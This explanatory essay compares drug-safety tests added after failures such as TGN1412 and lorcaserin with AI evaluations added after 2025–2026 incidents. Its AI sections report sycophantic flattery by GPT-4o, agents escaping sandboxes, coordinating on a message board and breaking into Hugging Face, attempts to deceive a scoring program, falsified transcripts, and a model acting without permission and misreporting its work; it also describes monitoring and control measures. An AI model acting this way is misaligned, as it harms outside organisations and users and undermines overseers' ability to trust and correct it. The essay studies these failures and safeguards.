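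The men's immune systems were releasing huge amounts of cytokines, signalling proteins that drive inflammation. The median level of one cytokine, TNF-α, rose from 3 picograms per millilitre of blood to almost 4,700 in four hours. Within a day all six men were in intensive care with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but the sickest man spent 21 days there, and some tissue in his fingers and toes died. Regulators found no contamination and no error in how the drug was made or given.

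TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so dosing a single volunteer would have revealed the danger. But the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, and with infusions ten minutes apart, staff would have started five more by then. *The calm after the cytokine storm* (St. Clair, 2008) argues that a longer gap would have spared the other five men.

### Why the earlier tests missed it

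TeGenero had considered this kind of reaction and measured cytokines in monkeys, because other antibodies that act on immune cells were known to release cytokines in patients. According to St. Clair, cynomolgus monkeys received four weekly doses of 5 or 50 mg/kg. At the higher dose, three cytokines rose moderately but TNF-α did not change significantly, and TeGenero judged the risk of a cytokine storm to be fairly low. The review *TGN1412* argues that even this small release should have prompted more caution.

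The monkeys had seemed a good choice because TGN1412 binds to their CD28 much as it does to the human protein. St. Clair repeated an early explanation for the failure, that monkey and human CD28 differ by four amino acids in the part outside the cell. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* ruled this out by sequencing CD28 from 25 monkeys and showing that this part was identical to the human one in all of them.

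The important difference was which cells carry CD28. Effector memory T cells remain in the body after an earlier infection and can release cytokines quickly when stimulated again. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) found in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* that the CD4+ type of these cells carries CD28 in humans but not in any of the species used to test the drug's safety. In the monkeys, TGN1412 therefore had nothing to bind to on the cells that probably caused the storm. This may not be the whole explanation. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review, says that researchers also underestimated the role of the antibody's stem, which attaches to receptors on other cells.

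Tests on human cells could have revealed the danger, but TeGenero had done few of them. ScienceBusiness' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that the company ran its tests in solution, where the cells did not produce a cytokine storm. A British government laboratory took six months to reproduce the reaction. It succeeded by drying TGN1412 onto plastic before adding human blood cells, and also by mixing the blood cells with the kind of cells that line blood vessels. Monkey blood cells did not respond the same way.

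A positive control might not have exposed the problem either. Eastwood and colleagues found that other antibodies with this side effect release cytokines mainly from natural killer cells, a different type of white blood cell. A laboratory could have shown that its test detected those antibodies and still have missed TGN1412. The new QT tests were no help, because the men's electrocardiograms were normal even while their lungs and kidneys were failing.

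The expert group that the British government set up to investigate concluded that the preclinical studies had not predicted a safe dose, "even though current regulatory requirements were met". *Establishing risk of human experimentation with drugs* (Kenter and Cohen, 2006) traces many of those requirements to guidelines from 1983, when most new drugs were small molecules that acted in familiar ways. Animal studies became less reliable as companies developed drugs more selective for human targets.

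### How TeGenero chose the dose

TeGenero based its starting dose on the highest dose that had caused no harm in monkeys. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, sets out the steps:

- The monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg.
- Adjusting for body surface area gives an equivalent human dose of about 16 mg/kg.
- The usual safety factor of at least 10 reduces this to 1.6 mg/kg.
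- TeGenero went further and chose 0.1 mg/kg, which is 160 times lower than the equivalent human dose.

This was cautious by the standards of the time. But if monkeys cannot have the reaction, a company cannot use their safe dose to estimate the dose that would cause the reaction in people, whatever safety factor it applies.

Sims, a toxicologist at AstraZeneca, was a member of an industry task force that proposed starting from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans. For TGN1412, researchers can estimate this from the share of CD28 molecules that the drug would occupy. A man weighing 70 kg who receives 0.1 mg/kg gets 7 mg. Spread through 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of the blood, this gives a concentration of about 18.7 nanomoles per litre (nM). If *C* is the concentration and *K* is the concentration at which half the targets are occupied, then approximately:

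share occupied = *C*/(*C* + *K*)

This has the same form as the formula for hERG block. For TGN1412, *K* is 1.88 nM, so the first dose given to a human would have occupied 18.7/(18.7 + 1.88), or about 91%, of the available CD28.

High occupancy may be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, but Sims suggests staying below about 10% for one that activates CD28. Reaching 10% requires a concentration of *K*/9, or 0.21 nM, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, roughly a hundredth of what the volunteers received.

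Sims reached a similar answer from cell experiments. TeGenero had derived TGN1412 from a mouse antibody that began to affect human T cells at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that level in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or between 0.003 and 0.004 mg/kg, although nobody knew whether the two antibodies were equally potent.

The occupancy figure was an estimate. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported laboratory measurements of about 45% to 80% at the trial dose, lower than the calculation suggests but still far above 10%.

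St. Clair cautions that probably nobody will ever know whether a lower dose would have made the reaction milder. A low starting dose only postpones the problem, because researchers have to raise the dose until the drug has an effect, and TeGenero had planned to go up to 2 mg/kg. But if it had started at 0.001 mg/kg and tripled the dose each time, four groups would have received smaller doses before a fifth received 0.08 mg/kg, close to the dose that caused the disaster. The investigators might have seen a mild reaction in one of those four groups and stopped.

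### The European guidelines of 2007 and 2017

The British expert group made 22 recommendations, nine of them about trial design. It wanted investigators to treat volunteers one at a time, with enough time between them to see any reaction. The group also backed the industry task force's method for choosing a starting dose (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). The EMA published a draft guideline in March 2007, just over a year after the trial (European Medicines Agency, *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation*, 2007), and the final version took effect that September. According to Applied Clinical Trials, companies now had to discuss how the drug works, what it targets and whether the animals they tested were relevant to humans.

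Some of these changes were more general than others. The laboratory test with TGN1412 fixed to a surface can identify another antibody that acts in the same way, but it may not detect other kinds of harm. A very low first dose and a gap between volunteers can protect people from a reaction that nobody has thought of, as long as the reaction is milder at low doses and appears before the next person is treated.

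The next disaster, in Rennes, France, in January 2016, did not appear that quickly. A healthy volunteer died and others went to hospital after taking repeated doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. When the EMA wrote its 2007 guideline, companies usually tested single doses in one trial and repeated doses in another. By 2016 many were combining these stages in one trial, which left less time to study the results of one stage before starting the next.

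The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which revised the 2007 text and took effect in February 2018, covers these combined trials. It applies to all new chemical and biological drugs, whereas the 2007 draft was about potentially high-risk ones. Its main recommendations include:

- The first dose for healthy volunteers should normally be lower than the dose expected to produce the drug's intended effect. How much lower depends partly on how well researchers understand the target and how relevant the animal results are.
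- The company should set the highest permitted exposure and the largest permitted increase between doses in advance.
- Repeated doses should not normally expose volunteers to more of the drug than single doses have already done.
- Researchers should review the data from the single-dose stage before they start giving repeated doses.

Such disasters are extremely rare. Andersen (2017), on the blog of a company that runs clinical trials, cites an EMA figure of about 3,100 first-in-human trials since 2005 and mentions two severe cases, London and Rennes. One happened before the 2007 guideline and one after it, and two cases are too few to tell whether the guideline made trials safer.

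### The lorcaserin trial

Lorcaserin, sold as Belviq, reduces appetite by activating a serotonin receptor in the brain. In its main trials, patients taking it lost about 3 kg more than those on placebo. Two earlier weight-loss drugs had caused harm: fenfluramine damaged heart valves, and sibutramine raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. When the FDA approved lorcaserin in 2012, it therefore required the manufacturer to run a cardiovascular outcome trial.

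*Next Generation of Weight Management Medications*, a 2015 review, says that European regulators were already concerned about unexplained tumours in rodents and possible damage to heart valves, although neither had appeared in human studies. The company withdrew its European application in 2013 after the EMA's scientific committee concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the risks (*A Systematic Review of the European Rapid Alert System*), but American patients could still get the drug.

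The required trial, CAMELLIA-TIMI 61, ran from January 2014 to June 2018. It enrolled 12,000 overweight or obese people who had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it, and followed them for a median of three years and three months. FDA (2020) gives a hazard ratio for MACE of 1.005, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.842 to 1.198. The upper limit was well below the trial's risk margin of 1.4. The drug also had a modest effect on weight. *Pharmacological Treatments and Natural Biocompounds in Weight Management* reports that after a year, 39% of patients on lorcaserin had lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 17% on placebo.

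But 462 patients (7.7%) on lorcaserin developed cancer, compared with 423 (7.1%) on placebo. The FDA estimated one additional cancer for every 470 patients treated for a year. Pancreatic, colorectal and lung cancers contributed to the difference. No difference was apparent in the first months, but the gap widened the longer patients took the drug.

CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 was designed to count cardiovascular events, but its investigators also recorded cancers, and about 96% of patients completed the study. They therefore found lorcaserin's cancer risk in the same way that heart failure was found with saxagliptin, without needing to know how the drug might cause cancer. TeGenero's tests, by contrast, could have revealed the danger of TGN1412 only if the company had chosen an animal with CD28 on the right cells or had presented the antibody to human cells in the right way.

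An outcome trial could not have protected the men in London, however, because thousands of people have to take a drug before such a trial can find anything. Outcome trials are also slow. The FDA did not warn the public about lorcaserin and cancer until about 18 months after the trial ended, more than seven years after it approved the drug.

### Was the cancer risk real?

The cancer result was not statistically significant. If the two groups were equal in size, the risk ratio is 462/423, or about 1.09, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.25. If the drug had no effect on cancer, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five. The FDA had also examined many other outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

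According to *Obesity, diabetes, and cancer*, the published report of CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 found no imbalance in cancers, but the FDA's review, with follow-up data, did. The review's researchers then combined the trial with three earlier ones and found a similar excess. This adds little independent support, because CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 provided most of the cancers.

The widening gap is better evidence that the risk was real. Cancers usually take years to develop, so a drug that causes them would probably make little difference at first. The tumours in rodents also make the finding more plausible. But people who search a finished trial for patterns can often find one that seems to make sense.

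In January 2020 the FDA said that it "cannot conclude that lorcaserin contributes to the cancer risk" (FDA's *Safety clinical trial shows possible increased risk of cancer with weight-loss medicine*, 2020). A month later, after completing its review, it said that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits and asked the manufacturer, Eisai, to withdraw it, and Eisai agreed.

If the FDA had applied the trial's 1.4 risk margin to cancer, lorcaserin would have passed, and it would also have met the stricter 1.3 margin for diabetes drugs, since the upper limit was about 1.25. But cancer was common enough in these patients for a small relative increase to matter. One extra case per 470 patients a year is about 210 per 100,000, far more than the torsade cases expected among the same number of terfenadine users. The FDA decided, without proof of harm, that this was too great a risk for a drug with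 a modest benefit, especially when patients had other ways to lose weight.

A trial with a 90% chance of confirming a 9% increase in cancer would need about 5,400 patients to develop cancer, six times as many as in CAMELLIA-TIMI 61. With similar patients and follow-up, it would have to enrol more than 70,000 people, and no company is likely to run such a trial for a drug it has withdrawn. Some later accounts leave out the uncertainty. For example, *Current and Emerging Parenteral and Peroral Medications for Weight Loss*, a 2025 review, states that lorcaserin contributed to an overall increase in cancers.

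## Tests that AI developers added after failures in 2025 and 2026

In the US, a company can release a new AI model without regulatory approval. It largely chooses its own evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, expanded their testing after failures in 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT flattered its users after an update, it sometimes responded badly to people in mental distress, and models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests.

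### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

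By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could replace the faulty version within days because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls, whereas terfenadine stayed on sale for years after the first warnings.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses using several reward signals and makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Terfenadine was also dangerous mainly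 in combination with other drugs, but the investigators in its trials did not evaluate those combinations before release, whereas OpenAI did evaluate its combined changes.

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, in which the model answers prepared questions on subjects such as maths and coding | Generally good results |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |
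| Spot checks by experienced staff | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but they focused on people who might misuse the model and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged the behaviour. Because the risk had already been recognised, the episode is closer to cisapride, which the FDA approved with ECGs on file that showed a longer QT interval, than to terfenadine.

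A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users' approval is a marker of how useful a model is, and flattery can raise approval while making the model less useful. With more users, OpenAI would have measured their approval more precisely and become more confident in a bad update.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, even though the results of its automated evaluations and A/B tests looked good. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to give those results more weight than its testers' impressions. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the testers' complaint was vague and none of them had explicitly named sycophancy. It would have been hard to say what OpenAI needed to fix before the release.

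OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination (stating false information as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. The second promise may matter more, because a poor result on hallucination or deception had not directly blocked a release before. OpenAI had measured both mostly to track progress.

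OpenAI adopted the sycophancy test voluntarily and mentioned no legal duty to run it. In August 2025, the company said its next main model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. It did not report that a sycophancy score had delayed or blocked the release.

### Users in distress or dependent on a chatbot

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It was already researching emotional reliance on chatbots but had not made that research part of its launch process. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it still had no standard test for emotional reliance or for mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm.

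By then, families were suing chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations.

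On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add two subjects to its standard safety tests for future models. The first is emotional reliance, where a user may be growing attached to the model at the expense of other people, their wellbeing or their obligations. The second is mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI also estimated how many users showed signs of each problem in a given week.

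| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The last column uses the user count OpenAI gave in April, and some people belong in more than one row. The figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. As with rosiglitazone and heart attacks, only a comparison between similar groups could show whether chatbots make psychosis or suicidal thoughts more common.

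About 1 in 10,000 messages (0.01%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the rule of three, OpenAI would have to draw about 30,000 messages at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

These messages are also difficult to find automatically because they are rare, at about 100 in a million. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of all others would raise about 90 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. For similar reasons, OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially.

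The company therefore built its tests from difficult conversations instead of typical ones, much as Honig's team gave volunteers terfenadine with ketoconazole. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results. A system card describes a developer's safety testing of a model. The scores are the share of responses that another AI model judged not to break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | Model of 15 August 2025 | Model of 3 October 2025 |
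|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health emergencies (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI ran the two new tests on the August model only after launching it. The model did fairly well on the older self-harm tests, so their results would have revealed little of the problem.

The improvement in the new scores is probably exaggerated. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. A new model that made as many mistakes, but in different conversations, would have scored higher. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the October model and to define a good response.

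Outside the automated tests, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses and found that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated from real conversations that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. These measures use different comparison models, so they do not give a single figure, but they all suggest that the October model was better.

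Both new tests are marker tests. They score what the model writes and cannot show whether users recover, see their friends more often or stay alive. To learn that, OpenAI would need something like an outcome trial comparing different versions of the model.

OpenAI presented these tests, too, as its own decision. It ran them again on GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and published the scores in that model's system card. The work behind the tests shaped the October update, which OpenAI trained to handle these conversations better, but the company did not say that either test blocked a release.

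### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, two serious failures happened during the tests themselves. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a security flaw in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents.

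Agents got around these barriers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to its production systems and some private data, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

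METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

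OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack software, and had left off many of its usual safeguards so that they would not hide the models' full ability. The evaluation did not measure whether a model would attack only the software it had permission to attack. As with TGN1412, the harm came while the product was still far from release, so a test just before release would have been too late.

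The message board arose mainly because of tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to go beyond what the task allowed.

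OpenAI and METR emphasize different reasons for the agents' behavior. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained each answer. This difference affects test design, because a test that checked only for stolen answers would miss agents trying to deceive the scoring program.

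Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. A new evaluation would not have corrected this, because the staff who saw the evidence did not recognise how serious it was or pass it to people who would.

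### How OpenAI changed its testing and monitoring

After the attack, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. A test under those conditions alone could have suggested the model was almost safe. OpenAI also needs the result without these protections, for the same reason that volunteers in a thorough QT study take a high dose.

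Even the lower rate might not be reassuring when agents can influence each other. A hundredfold reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven, but a single agent started the main message board, and many others joined after finding it. An average across agents working alone could badly underestimate what a large group would do.

The larger change was in monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and another AI model can check these steps for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI already monitored much of its training and internal coding work this way, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity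 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitor during the investigation to better recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so it may do less well on a different one. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's report and planned remedies were outside the scope of its investigation. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on those records.

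The monitoring had a better test on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came 11 days after agents regained internet access. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the September run, so detection had improved more than the response.

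OpenAI also promised to run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, on models that it uses only internally. One of these models was behind most of the attack. The company also promised to audit models for kinds of failure that no existing test covers, which is closer to open-ended testing.

These changes slowed development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. After the September incident, it stopped training its most powerful models, evaluating them, and using them with tools until it had added more safeguards.

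### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own evaluation runs, more than 141,000 of them according to Fortune (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the review had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but this rate does not measure how readily Claude would do this, because most runs presumably gave it no opportunity.

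In these cases the models did not have to escape, because an outside organisation had set up the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, while telling Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. In its preliminary analysis, Anthropic also attributes the attacks to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

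Anthropic's tests had already revealed both tendencies, and earlier system cards described them, but the company had not protected its evaluations against them. It relied mostly on the test environment being set up correctly, and for most evaluations it ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished.

Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It then introduced a classifier that automatically detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape the test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar system for training and kept some high-risk training environments closed until staff could review them.

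The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Before the evaluation, testers should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access.
- They should confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when it does not.
- They should tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has set up the sandbox wrongly, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
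- They should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity while it works, and stop the run if it goes beyond its permitted scope.

Anthropic then ran an experiment with something like a positive control, a model it deliberately trained in 80 environments where cheating could earn a high score. It placed the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had already released, did not misbehave as much.

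The experiment showed that the simulations could detect a badly behaved model. Passing them does not show that a model is safe, because Claude models had already broken into real systems. The simulations also drew on known incidents, and another AI model generated the results of every action, so the tested models may have behaved differently than they would with real computers.

The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks, and a Code of Practice gives the details. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said it made these changes because of a legal duty. Anthropic's requirements bind outside testers in practice because it controls their access to its unreleased models.

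### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, internal tests stopped an OpenAI release. The company had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. According to Mint's account of that report, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

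GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely to become "lazy" when a task was difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had tested only for laziness, the new model would have looked like a clear improvement. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

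Neither account says that OpenAI introduced the decisive tests because of the summer's incidents. The connection is plausible because in August the company had promised more evaluations for unauthorised actions and deception. But after the GPT-4o episode it had already promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it may have been running these tests before July.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by then.

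OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standards, and could have released it if it had judged the results differently. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and has asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety verification. If the court agrees, that verification would become a legal requirement, at least while the order lasts.

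## Whether a list of past failures can anticipate new kinds of AI danger

Drug regulators and AI developers have added many of their tests in response to individual failures. Regulators have had years to learn what the drug tests can find, but the AI tests are all less than two years old.

| Trigger | What the added test measures | Did it catch the listed harm? | Did it catch an unlisted one? | Later relaxation |
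|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terfenadine and cisapride | Average change in QTc | Yes, as a marker: 70 of 424 recent reports concerned drugs that lengthen QTc | No | Since 2015, ECGs from early trials can replace the separate study |
| Rosiglitazone | Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths | Nine large trials found no excess | Yes: heart failure, amputations and eye disease | The FDA withdrew the rule in 2020 |
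| Fenfluramine and sibutramine | The same events, in patients taking lorcaserin | The trial found no excess | Yes: a possible cancer risk | None: it applied to one drug, which has left the market |
| TGN1412 | Reactions to a very low first dose, one volunteer at a time | Too few cases to tell | Possible in principle, but a volunteer died in Rennes in 2016 | None: the EMA broadened its guideline in 2017 |
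| The GPT-4o update | Sycophancy | OpenAI called GPT-5 less sycophantic, but reported no blocked release | None reported | None |
| ChatGPT users in distress | Whether replies follow OpenAI's rules | Yes: the August 2025 model scored 50.7% and 27.3% on the two new tests | None reported | None |
| Attacks by AI agents on outside organisations | Whether agents exceed their permitted scope | Yes: a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes in September 2026 | None reported | None |

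The outcome trials provided the clearest examples of tests finding harms that were not on the list of past failures. A thorough QT study can reveal little beyond the heart's electrical recovery, and most of the new AI tests are similarly narrow because each scores one kind of behaviour.

### Why testing for past harms makes sense

Medicines tend to harm people in familiar ways. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) sorts withdrawals from around the world, nearly all between 1953 and 2013, by type of harm.

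| Type of harm | Medicines withdrawn | Share of the 462 |
|---|---|---|
| Liver damage | 81 | 18% |
| Immune reactions | 79 | 17% |
| Damage to the nervous system | 76 | 16% |
| Damage to the heart | 63 | 14% |
| Cancer | 61 | 13% |
| Damage to the blood | 53 | 11% |
| Abuse and dependence | 52 | 11% |

The numbers add up to 465, so some medicines appear more than once. Harms also recur within a single drug class. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* notes that most weight-loss drugs have been withdrawn because of side effects, and that heart and psychiatric problems remain the main concerns with newer ones.

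These categories are broad, however. Damage to the heart includes both torsade de pointes and the valve damage caused by fenfluramine, which a thorough QT study would not detect. The record may also make harms look more repetitive than they are, because a drug is not withdrawn for a harm that nobody recognises. In 71% of the withdrawals, the best available evidence was case reports, and doctors mostly report what they have learned to suspect.

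Waiting for reports is also slow. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median gap of six years between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal. For medicines launched after 1960, the gap was three years, and it did not consistently shorten after that. A test before approval can avoid this delay if the harm is already on the list.

Listed tests are also easier to enforce. Every company knows that the upper bound in a thorough QT study must be below 10 ms, and a reviewer can compare hundreds of drugs against that figure. An instruction to look for anything dangerous has no pass mark, so two competent examiners might search the same AI model for a month and find different problems, and a developer that reported none might have searched badly.

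A good test can also detect risks in products unlike those that prompted it. Many unrelated drugs block the hERG channel, so the hERG test can identify a risky drug from a class that has never harmed anyone's heart. AI developers might get similar coverage by testing whether a model exceeds its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra did in ordinary tasks. Such a test might predict trouble in a bank or hospital where no agent has yet misbehaved. But pharmacologists can measure hERG block directly, and nobody has shown that these AI failures share one underlying cause.

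### What a list leaves out

A list of past harms cannot include a kind of harm that has never happened. *Certified Safe* calls one version of this the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators set standards in the false belief that future harms cannot be much worse than past ones or very different from them. It is named after the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that people assume the largest river they have seen is the largest there is.

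A list of past failures can also draw attention away from other dangers. Some scientists worry that the focus on QTc leads companies to overlook other toxicities. OpenAI likewise released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, because the update did well on the things the company had measured.

How often should a tester expect something that is not on the list? Statisticians have a simple estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking and Good published in 1953. If there have been *N* cases so far, and *N*₁ types have appeared exactly once, then:

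chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ *N*₁/*N*

To see why, imagine setting aside one past case and asking whether the others would have prepared anyone for it. They would not have if it was the only case of its type, which is true of *N*₁/*N* of the cases.

The algebra gives the same result. If type *i* makes up a fraction *pᵢ* of all cases, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *N* cases is *N* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of *N*₁, and dividing by *N* leaves:

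Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹

This is the chance that a case belongs to a type that was absent from the *N* − 1 cases before it.

Suppose a regulator has records of 20 harmful drugs. Eight damaged the liver, five caused torsade, three caused immune reactions, and the other four each caused a different kind of harm. Four kinds of harm have appeared only once, so the chance that the next harmful drug causes a new kind is about 4/20, or 20%. With so few cases, this estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

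The answer also depends on how broadly the regulator defines a type. For example, a list might contain six AI failures: the flattery of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's poor replies to people in distress, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins. If the attack and the break-ins are one type, two types have appeared once, and the estimate is 2/6, or 33%. But someone could reasonably combine the first two as "telling vulnerable people what they want to hear". No type would then have appeared only once, and the estimate would be zero.

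When a list of past failures helps regulators stop harmful drugs, new types of harm make up a larger share of those that remain. Out of 100 harmful drugs like those in the regulator's records, about 80 would cause known types of harm and 20 would cause new ones. If the tests stopped 60 of the 80, 40 harmful drugs would reach patients, and half of them would cause new types of harm. So if most of the failures a regulator sees are unfamiliar, the list may be working well.

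The estimate depends on future cases coming from the same source as past ones, in the same proportions. This is roughly true of drugs, because human bodies change little from one drug to the next. TGN1412 was an exception, which arose when companies began making antibodies with very specific human targets.

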